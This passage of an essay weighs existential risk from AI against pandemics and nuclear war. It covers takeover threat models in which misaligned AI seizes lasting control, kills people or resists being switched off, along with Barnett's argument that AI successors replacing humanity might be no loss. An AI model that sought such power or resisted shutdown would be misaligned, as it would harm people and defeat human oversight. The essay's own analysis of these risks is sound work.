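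| Risk | The 1% counts as biology | The 1% counts as AI | The 1% counts as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| AI | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Sum | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

Biology ranks first in one column and AI ranks first in the other two, even though all three columns describe the same world. The last column also overstates the total by one percentage point.

Only the 2% can support the argument against prioritising AI safety, because the argument's first two premises leave out dangers that depend on AI. Moving the shared 1% into the biology row would mean treating a danger that AI creates as a reason to worry less about AI.

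Not all AI safety work would reduce the shared risk. Research that makes an AI better at following its user's wishes would not stop a terrorist from using it, and might even help them. Better vaccines would reduce the shared risk without changing the AI. The safest approach is to give the 1% shared risk a separate row and estimate how much of it each kind of work would prevent.

The choice matters less when the other risks are far apart. Ajeya Cotra estimated the risk at 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology. If these estimates don't overlap, moving one percentage point from AI to biology would still leave AI first. But if half of the AI risk were biological, moving that half would put biology first for any figures in those ranges. For example, 20% for AI and 3% for biology would become 10% and 13%.

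## What if AI takes control without killing everyone?

Many people who prioritise AI safety worry less about extinction than about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Billions of people could survive a takeover and never again have a say in what happens to them or their descendants. That could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

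Even people who expect AI to kill everyone often group extinction together with a takeover that people survive. Nate Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but when Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book, they asked for the probability of "extinction or severe disempowerment" as a single outcome. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, likewise describes a prevailing approach that tries to avoid futures of roughly zero value, whether through extinction or takeover by misaligned AI.

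### How many takeovers would end in extinction?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and would kill about half of all living people on average. He thinks an AI with total power and no interest in people would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might boil the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to do so. It might get that wish from its training, or it might expect someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing us.

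Greenblatt estimates a roughly 70% chance that such a slight motive exists and is enough. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that actively want people dead, and most of the rest to killing that helps an AI win or keep power.

*But why would the AI kill us?* takes the opposing view that an AI truly indifferent to us would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Greenblatt more or less agrees about a truly indifferent AI, so the dispute is over whether an AI that seized power would care about us even slightly. One of his readers put the chance of that at no more than 10–15%, arguing that anyone who could make an AI care about people in the right way could probably have prevented the takeover too. MacAskill is more optimistic than Greenblatt and gives the human species perhaps an 80% chance of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers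 it.

Nobody can test these guesses, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort. He thinks the exact figure shouldn't much change what people do, because any survivors would still have lost control of the future.

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover this century is 10%, and a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. That gives a 2.5% chance of AI-caused extinction and a 7.5% chance of takeover with survivors. If no AI could kill the last survivors, the chance of AI-caused extinction would fall to 0%, but the chance of takeover could still be 10%. A pandemic is different because it doesn't take control of anything. If it can't kill nearly everyone, it can only cause an existential catastrophe by leaving survivors who never recover.

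Evidence that mass killing is hard should still slightly lower the estimated chance of an AI takeover, because an AI that could kill billions of people would find it easier to threaten governments or destroy their armies. A war between humans could also leave one regime in permanent control of the world without killing most people. But dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, and the likeliest way to prevent that involves advanced AI.

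The takeover objection also weakens one defence of AI safety, which is that easy extinction would help a hostile AI too. If nearly all the existential risk from AI comes from takeover, that risk barely rises when extinction is easier. Suppose it is 10% whether extinction is hard or easy, while the chance that people cause extinction is 0.1% if it is hard and 2% if it is easy. The risk from AI is much larger in both cases, but it is 100 times the human risk if extinction is hard and only 5 times if it is easy.

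### The shift among longtermists

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson says that over the past decade longtermists have gone from concentrating on events that would kill everyone to worrying more about outcomes that most people would survive. Her evidence is mainly her own impression. In the comments, MacAskill added results from a survey he ran at a summit on existential security in February 2026. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people responded, and he warned that they probably weren't typical.

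In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) credits MacAskill's essays with a dramatic change of mind about what to prioritise, though the writer now works for Forethought, which published the essays. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, agreed that priorities had shifted in the last two years but remembered the earlier period differently. He thought the community had focused unusually heavily on extinction just before the shift, and had talked more about positive visions of the future a decade ago.

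Much of this shift is away from AI takeover as well as extinction, and towards a growing concern that a small group of people will use AI to seize power. Hutchinson gives several reasons why this shift might make sense. AI systems now understand vague human requests quite well, so it seems less likely that they will pursue completely alien goals. AI is also advancing gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. And the US federal government seems unusually opposed to AI safety legislation.

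She is unsure how far to follow the trend. Extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of almost everything else people do tend to fade over centuries. Some causes of the trend also have little to do with the evidence. For example, the turmoil on OpenAI's board made people's hunger for power more vivid, and it is easier to build a coalition against concentration of power. She suspects she is partly just deferring to the general mood.

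In response to her point about permanence, Ben Millwood argued that preventing extinction now has a lasting effect only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Otherwise, it only delays extinction. Many people expect settling space to lower the risk, but if it protects the species, it might also protect its institutions and ideas, including bad ones.

MacAskill's reply went further, saying that AI safety "isn't about preventing 'extinction' in the relevant sense". He expects people to survive in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to settle space in essentially all of them. He thinks there will almost certainly be a future, and that AI safety is about who guides it. He gave a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event meaningfully changes the long-term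 value of civilisation.

A commenter, Jari, asked whether the 1% estimate accounted for mirror life, or for inventions that make destroying the world much easier. This is a fair challenge, since the estimate depends on the world staying hard to destroy. MacAskill's figures have also varied. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he had given a 1–5% chance of reaching a point of no return this century, after which all intelligent life descended from Earth would eventually die out. The two estimates are worded slightly differently, and both were quick answers in a comment thread.

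MacAskill counts an AI civilisation as a continuation of life from Earth, which not everyone accepts. *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), a forum debate, defined "our" extinction as the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life. William Kiely ignored that definition when voting, because under it an AI could kill every human without causing an extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that most existential risk from AI wouldn't lead to human extinction, and that even when it did, an intelligence from Earth would remain and could act in the universe. Whether that is reassuring depends on how valuable such an intelligence would be.

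### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that even AI-caused extinction would destroy most of the value of the future. He is responding to a common argument for delaying AI, which holds that even a small cut in risk is worth a long wait, because an existential catastrophe would wipe out nearly all future value whereas a delay would only postpone it. Barnett accepts this reasoning for a giant asteroid, because an impact that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But he argues that civilisation would carry on after an AI takeover, with or without people.

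Barnett's next step relies on impartial utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, no matter whose it is. Someone who holds this view can't prefer a human future merely because humans are in it. If AIs can have well-being, or preferences that matter morally, their civilisation might contain as much value as ours would have, or more. Barnett thinks we know too little about the goals of future AIs to assume their civilisation would contain less. He concludes that people who treat replacement by AI as the loss of everything are mostly expressing a preference for their own species. He also compares this replacement to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next.

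Barnett still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people alive when it happened. But he argues that those people would also lose from delay if advanced AI could cure diseases and ageing. Suppose the risk from AI is 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it, while AI-driven medicine could have prevented 68 million deaths a year. The pause would then lower each person's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point, but lead to 680 million preventable deaths, equal to 8.3% of the world's population. This assumes AI could have prevented nearly every death in the world from the first year, which is very optimistic. The argument also applies only to delay, not to safety research that can go on while AI develops.

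Barnett admits that a utilitarian could still object to AI successors if they weren't conscious. At the symposium, David Manheim said that a takeover by AI without sentience seemed the most likely default, since nobody knows how to create sentience. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, also doubted that AI successors would matter morally. When a critic raised a similar objection to Barnett's essay, he replied that economic pressure would push AIs to become more like people, with complex preferences, and that his argument works as long as a large number of them matter morally. The critic answered that an AI might act as if it had preferences and still not matter morally.

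A different objection applies even if the AIs are conscious. People today share genes and a culture with the next generation, so they can expect it to care about many of the same things. They have much less reason to expect this of an AI whose goals went wrong. Barnett answered that future AIs won't be arbitrary minds, because people will train them on human data, and that humans also disagree about what matters.

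His answer is a reasonable defence of AI successors in general, but it is much weaker as a defence of the particular AIs that would cause extinction. An AI that killed eight billion people against their will would have shown that it cared very little about their well-being, which is some evidence that it would care little about anyone else's.

Other critics rejected the impartial standard. One argued that most people want humanity to continue, apart from not wanting to die themselves, which is why the film *Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children, seems so bleak. Barnett replied that if people cared that much about humanity, they would save far more for future generations. But as the critic pointed out, one person's savings hardly affect whether humanity survives, so saving little is weak evidence of not caring.

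Barnett also imagined a choice between 100 years of utopia followed by painless extinction, and two hellish years after which new humans replace everyone alive. Most people would surely choose the utopia. This shows that they wouldn't make every possible sacrifice for the survival of the species, but not that they would let it die out to avoid a small one.

If Barnett is right, the argument against prioritising AI safety becomes stronger. A pandemic that killed everyone would destroy far more value than an AI that replaced us, because it would leave no AI civilisation behind. It would then matter a great deal how easily people could cause such a pandemic.

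### Could intelligent life evolve again?

Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argued that people who want a great future for intelligent life should consider how a catastrophe would affect other species as well as humans. He estimated that Earth will stay habitable for another 600 million years. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, a species such as the chimpanzee might develop human-level intelligence in that time. A hostile AI that had killed all humans would probably prevent this by killing any rivals that evolved later. It might also threaten life on other planets, making it what *Not all x-risk is the same* calls an "unbounded" risk.

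This supports the opposite conclusion from Barnett's argument, but the two can be combined. Let the future under human control be worth 1, and suppose an AI civilisation that replaced us would be worth v. Suppose also that if a pandemic wiped us out, intelligent life would evolve again with probability r and build a civilisation worth w. AI-caused extinction then loses 1 − v and extinction by pandemic loses 1 − rw, so AI-caused extinction is worse whenever v is less than rw.

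Purely as an illustration, Harling assumed a 30% chance that intelligent life would re-evolve after a pandemic wiped out humanity. If the new species would do as well as us, extinction caused by AI is worse than extinction caused by a pandemic unless the AI civilisation is worth at least 0.3 times as much as ours. If the new species would do only a tenth as well, the threshold falls to 0.03.

A 30% chance of re-evolution reduces the loss from a pandemic by at most 30%. Published estimates of the chance that a pandemic causes extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so re-evolution is unlikely to determine which of the two risks ranks higher.

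MacAskill thinks technologically capable life would probably evolve again if humans went extinct, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen told the symposium that evolution may be unlikely to produce a second species that builds up technology from one generation to the next. If Mogensen is right, an engineered pandemic that kills everyone might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to end. The organisms most able to kill every human, such as mirror bacteria, could also do the most damage to other species.

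One of Harling's readers pointed out that if evolution produces intelligence easily, people will probably find it easier to build, so advanced AI should arrive sooner. Someone who is confident that intelligence would evolve again therefore has reason to think the risk from AI is higher, as well as to discount the loss from a pandemic.

What each outcome would cost depends on whether we care about the survival of humans, their control over the future, or the existence of any flourishing civilisation:

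| Outcome | Lost if human survival matters | Lost if human control matters | Lost if any flourishing civilisation counts | Does the difficulty of extinction matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover with survivors | The people killed | Most of the future | The people killed, and any shortfall in what AI builds | Slightly, because the power to kill helps an AI take control |
| AI-caused extinction | Everyone and all later generations | The whole future | Everyone alive, and any shortfall in what AI builds | Yes, but if extinction is too hard, takeover is still possible |
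| Extinction by pandemic | Everyone and all later generations | The whole future | Everyone alive, and the future unless intelligence evolves again | Yes, it limits the whole risk |
| Collapse with recovery | The people killed | The people killed, and some time | The people killed, and some time | Yes, the harder extinction is, the more likely it is that people survive to recover |

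## Does a high risk from other causes make AI safety worth less?

If an engineered pandemic is going to kill everyone in 2060, preventing an AI catastrophe in 2050 gives humanity only ten more years. AI safety work is therefore worth less if something else is likely to end civilisation anyway. How much less it is worth depends mainly on whether the other danger ever goes away.

### A single century

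Suppose that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century with probability a, and everything else together does so with probability o, the background risk. If the two are independent, humanity gets through the century with probability (1 − a)(1 − o). Let V be the value of getting through. Work that cuts the AI risk by δ, from a to a − δ, then gains

δ(1 − o)V.

The factor 1 − o appears because AI safety work only makes a difference if humanity survives the other risks. If the background risk is 3%, a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk raises the chance of survival by 0.97 points. If the background risk is 30%, the same cut raises it by 0.70 points. So a tenfold increase in background risk lowers the value of AI safety work by only about 28%.

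The same discount applies to work on other risks. Cutting the background risk by δ gains δ(1 − a)V, so if the AI risk is 10%, a one-point cut in background risk is worth 0.90 points. This is slightly less than a one-point cut in AI risk is worth when the background risk is 3%, and somewhat more when it is 30%. This gives the argument against prioritising AI safety some support, but not much, because even at 30% the advantage would disappear if the same money could cut AI risk by about 1.3 times as much as background risk.

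### When the danger returns every century

The formula treats V as fixed. But if the background risk is high this century, it might be high in later centuries too, which would leave less of a future to save. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this undermines the common view that existential risk is both very high and astronomically valuable to reduce.

He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction from all causes. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

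v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − (1 − r). Rearranging gives S = (1 − r)/r, and the future is worth

v(1 − r)/r.

That is the value of four centuries if the risk per century is 20%, and of 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by δ and leaves later centuries as they were. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for the century itself and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The cut makes this outcome more likely by δ, so it is worth

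δv/r.

Cutting this century's risk by δ is worth 10δv at r = 0.1 but only 2δv at r = 0.5, so the same cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only r × v/r = v, however high the risk was.

Thorstad also considers the objection that later centuries could be much better than this one, with more people living better lives. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the reduction is worth 4.5v and 49,950v respectively. Growth makes the reduction more valuable in every case, but much more so when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive to the better centuries.

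This model supports the argument against AI safety much better than the single-century formula does. If the AI risk is 10% in every century, raising the background risk from 3% to 30% per century lowers the value of a cut in this century's AI risk from 7.6δv to 1.9δv, a fall of 75%.

But a one-century cut in pandemic risk also loses value, because the same short future follows it. The ratio between the two values is still (1 − o)/(1 − a), as it was for a single century. Thorstad's model is therefore mainly a reason to move money from existential risk to problems such as poverty, and only a slight reason to move it from AI safety to biosecurity.

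Even if humanity's future is short, reducing extinction risk still protects the people alive today. A one-percentage-point cut in that risk would save 82 million of them in expectation, or 57 million if there is also a 30% risk from other causes. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk might be worth doing for their sake alone.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", in which they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through, the risk falls to a low level and stays there.

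If the perils end with this century and the later risk is s per century, surviving this century is worth v/s. Reducing this century's risk by δ is then worth δv/s, which is 1,000δv if s is 0.1%. This value doesn't depend on how high today's risk is. The calculation is the same as the single-century one, with a very large V.

The fall has to come soon, though. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the perils:

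| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive it, should do a lot to survive. If the same danger will last all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, and might do better to enjoy themselves.

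Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall quickly and doubts all of them. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting more as a single community. But a country with 5% of the world's people that began to act for everyone would be acting for at most 20 times as many people, and Thorstad thinks a quick fall in risk would take a change orders of magnitude larger. This objection is a little hasty, because 20 times as much concern could lower the risk by more or less than a factor of 20, depending on how easy the risk is to reduce. But he is right that nobody has explained in much detail how wisdom would reduce the risk.

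The second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But in the model, risk grows with consumption, while most people who think the risk is high are worried about new technology. Spending on safety can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids could direct one at the Earth. And because each country bears only part of the harm of human extinction, each has a reason to leave the spending to others.

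The third is that people might settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth. Settlements many light years away would be safer, but they are probably millennia off.

Readers of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* questioned whether risk could stay constant. One pointed out that even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, and thought it should be much harder to kill 10²⁰ people than 10¹⁰. Thorstad replied that in most models, humanity has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling exponentially and fast. He accepts that this might happen, but wants an explanation of why it would.

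Another reader argued that a time of perils is no stranger than risk staying high. Extinction risk must have been low for most of history, or we wouldn't be here. A high risk now would already be surprising, and it is unclear why it should be more likely to stay high than to fall again. Others answered that if risk drifts at random, or rises steadily with technology, we should expect it to stay high. The reader partly agreed, but still thought it unreasonable to give a time of perils odds of one in 100,000 before looking at any evidence.

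We may not need to settle this, because even a modest chance that the perils will end soon makes reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, with a 90% chance that it stays there for ever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% next century. A cut of δ is then worth 0.9 × 5δv + 0.1 × 1,000δv, or about 105δv, compared with 5δv if the risk is sure to stay at 20%. A forum critique of Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. One commenter there complained that academic critics of longtermism give too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right. I think the argument from uncertainty is the best answer to Thorstad, although it only works if the chance of a safe future isn't tiny.

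### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks fits this debate well. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and builds up with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

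Nuclear war looks like a state risk, because it could happen in any year that countries keep large arsenals. Laboratory accidents do too. AI is harder to classify. The arrival of systems more capable than people might happen only once, but people could misuse those systems in any year after that.

The distinction matters here because it tells us which risks will still be around after this century. The table below again assumes that the AI risk this century is 10%, and gives the value of cutting it by δ:

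| After this century | Background risk 3% | Background risk 30% | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and background risks both continue | 7.6δv | 1.9δv | 75% |
| AI risk ends, background risk continues | 32δv | 2.3δv | 93% |
| Total risk falls to 0.1% per century | 970δv | 700δv | 28% |

The middle row is the best case for the argument against AI safety. If AI poses a one-time risk and people will always be able to kill everyone afterwards, humanity gains little by surviving AI. There is then also a reason to prefer other work, provided its effects last. With a background risk of 30% per century, lowering it by one point in every century is worth more than four times as much as lowering the AI risk by one point. Thorstad doubts that anyone today can affect the risk in very distant centuries, but at 30% humanity can expect to survive only two or three more centuries, so a reform that lasted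 a few hundred years would do most of the good of a permanent one.

In the bottom row, the other dangers also fade, and the fall returns to 28%. So whatever might make those dangers fade matters a great deal, and AI is one candidate.

### Safe AI as protection

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that a superintelligent AI with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death every day, and that risk adds up.

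If that is right, safe AI could be what ends the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader called this a straw man, arguing that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission because the claim that AI will fix everything needs a long argument of its own, but came to agree that it deserved more than a footnote. The omission limits what the paper can show about AI safety, since AI could still lower the risk even if all three of the paper's objections are sound.

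Whether a high background risk makes AI safety work more valuable depends on what would happen if the work failed. Suppose that safe AI would halve the background risk, and that the alternative is an AI catastrophe. In the single-century model, cutting AI risk by δ is then worth 0.985δV when the background risk is 3% and 0.85δV when it is 30%. That is a fall of 14%, compared with 28% if safe AI gave no protection. If safe AI removed all of the background risk, the value wouldn't fall at all. Under these assumptions, protection can at most cancel the loss in value caused by background risk.

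Now suppose that the alternative to safe AI is no advanced AI, perhaps because governments would forbid it until researchers knew how to make it safe. Raising the chance of safe AI by δ then gains only the protection that safe AI gives against other risks. That protection is worth 0.015δV at a background risk of 3% and 0.15δV at 30%, so the work is ten times as valuable at the higher risk. But companies are building more capable systems without waiting to learn how to make them safe, so the first case seems closer to our situation.

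In neither case does a high background risk make AI safety work nearly worthless, so long as safe AI would provide substantial protection.

### Safe or soon?

A high background risk is sometimes used to argue for getting AI soon, which is a different goal from making it safe. A state risk, which builds up the longer we stay in a dangerous state, is a reason to leave that state quickly. A step risk, which comes from making a transition, creates no general presumption for or against delay. If AI is a step that would end the state risks, then according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting exposes people to more state risk but gives them more time to reduce the risk of the transition.

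Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Suppose a year of research would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The chance of success would rise from 90% to 91%, a proportional increase of about 1.1%, so waiting a year is worthwhile if the background risk is below about 1.1% a year. A background risk of 30% per century is only about 0.36% a year, so waiting would still be worthwhile if a year of research lowered the AI risk by more than about a third of a percentage point.

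This calculation counts only humanity's survival and assumes that AI would remove all of the background risk as soon as it arrived. If AI would remove only part of that risk, only that part counts against waiting.

Bostrom's own conclusions favour more speed, but for a different reason. He considers only the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom will die of ordinary causes within decades. If they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. When he allows for safety research, many of his results favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for haste, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

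The 97% figure doesn't depend on anyone being able to cause human extinction, so it doesn't support an argument from that premise. It also doesn't show what would be best for future generations. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the paper leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, which Bostrom had originally planned to analyse.

Michael Dickens argues against haste more directly in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026). He accepts that synthetic biology is the biggest extinction risk apart from AI, but he thinks nobody can yet make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, because the science isn't advanced enough. AI would speed up the science. If it produced a century of progress in ten years, a danger that might otherwise have arrived in the 2120s could arrive by 2036, even if no AI model helped anyone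 make weapons. Governments would also have far less time to notice the danger and respond.

Dickens grants that a sufficiently powerful AI could later remove the biological danger, but only by taking away people's ability to use what they know, which he thinks means controlling more or less everything. The danger would therefore be brief only if AI went quickly from speeding up biology to controlling the world. A quick transition leaves little time to make the AI safe, so the risk of AI takeover is highest in the worlds where biological risk is lowest.

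The first half of this is persuasive, and it fits the evidence that humans can't yet cause extinction. It also undermines the timing rule, because the background risk might rise when AI arrives instead of falling. But Dickens dismisses the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant because better science would raise the risk above zero either way. That is true, but the risk could rise to one in a million or one in ten, and the quality of the defences could determine which.

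The best reply came from a commenter who agreed with most of the analysis but objected that it seemed to offer only two choices, speeding AI up or not. Developers can also steer AI, for example by training it for defensive work or using it to watch for early signs that someone is preparing a biological attack. The commenter thought such systems could be narrow and subject to checks and balances, and might provide a lot more time, though not an unlimited amount. If so, preventing a pandemic wouldn't require an AI that controls everything.

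Another commenter objected that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it, and gave computer security as a counterexample. When Anthropic's Mythos model could find many security flaws, a phased release gave defenders time to fix them before attackers could use the same tool. This approach may not work in medicine, where a vaccine has to reach billions of people. A further comment argued that defenders have the long-run advantage in computer security, but that nobody knows whether they have it in biology, and that the signs aren't encouraging.

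The same comment disputed Dickens's starting point. Its author guessed that some states have been able to engineer a world-ending pathogen for decades, and haven't done so because no state with the money wants to. No public evidence establishes this, but if it is true, AI did not create the danger, and protection against it is more urgent.

A high background risk still wouldn't make rushing AI development the best protection. *Biosecurity and AI risks and opportunities* points out that many defences against an AI-assisted pandemic are ordinary public health measures, such as better ventilation in public spaces. These would lower the risk from other causes, which would make waiting for safer AI less dangerous.

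## How do the risks compare in size, and where should the next effort go?

Few people have published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war side by side. The best known are Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he offers these numbers only to show the right order of magnitude.

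Ord reassessed the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after *The Precipice* was published. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear war had risen, while the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. His estimate of the total risk seems to have hardly changed. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a podcast interview with The Generalist, he still puts it at roughly one in six this century.

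### The forecasting tournament

The other main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had written.

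The forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers instead gave prizes for well-argued written explanations and paid participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts.

The organisers asked about pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, the organisers worried that a debate about how a disease could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey.

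The table compares Ord's figures with the tournament's medians and with Ajeya Cotra's 2025 estimates. The last column shows the risk from AI divided by the larger of the two non-AI risks.

| Estimate | What it counts | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 5.1 times |
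| Domain experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% | 3 times |
| Cotra, 2025 | Existential risk | 20–30% | 1–3% | no figure | 7 to 30 times |

Ord's and the superforecasters' pathogen figures cover only engineered diseases, while the experts' figure also includes natural ones. The expert row combines forecasts from three small groups, each forecasting in its own field, so it may not match any one person's views. Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biology as the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the biorisk experts' figure (1.01%) being higher than the nuclear experts' (0.55%).

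The rows also cover different outcomes. Ord's figure for AI includes takeovers that leave people alive, so it should be higher than a forecast of nearly everyone dying. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters', and the difference in outcomes can't explain most of that gap. Their estimates for nuclear war are nearly the same.

AI ranks first in every row, but in two of them by a factor of only three. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from pandemics at 1 in 30, so his pandemic estimate would have to triple to equal his AI estimate, if the latter stayed the same. But a discovery that raised the pandemic estimate could also raise the AI estimate, because a hostile AI could use the same means. If the AI estimate rose to 15%, the pandemic estimate would have to rise to 4.5 times its current value to match it.

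AI can also rank as the larger risk when estimates are very low. The reviewer of *The Precipice* who estimated the risk of extinction by engineered pandemic at 2 in a million gave 5 in a million for an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute includes the AI figure in its list of earlier forecasts.

### How the difficulty of killing everyone affected the forecasts

One of the tournament's teams wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI seeking resources, or trying to stop people from switching it off, would gain little by hunting them down. On this view, an AI would probably cause extinction only if that were its goal.

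Other participants replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of. It might also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, in which case living somewhere remote would be no protection.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, participants made the same argument about nuclear war, noting that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Like climate scientists, they disagreed a good deal about nuclear winter.

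The argument seems to have lowered the nuclear and biological forecasts much more than the AI forecasts. The tournament also asked how likely each danger was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which gives something to compare the extinction figures with:

| Forecasters and danger | More than 10% killed, by 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 left, by 2100 | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
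| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to how often a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Even so, the differences between risks are large. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone.

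This gives some support to the argument against prioritising AI safety. The superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction because they thought the other dangers would almost always leave survivors. If about one nuclear catastrophe in ten ended in extinction, instead of one in 54, their figures would put the extinction risk from nuclear war level with that from AI. If every catastrophe killed everyone, the extinction risk would be 4% from nuclear war and 2.13% from AI.

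The experts' ranking is more robust because they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause even the smaller catastrophe. AI would therefore still rank above nuclear war if every catastrophe killed everyone.

### Why the forecasters disagreed

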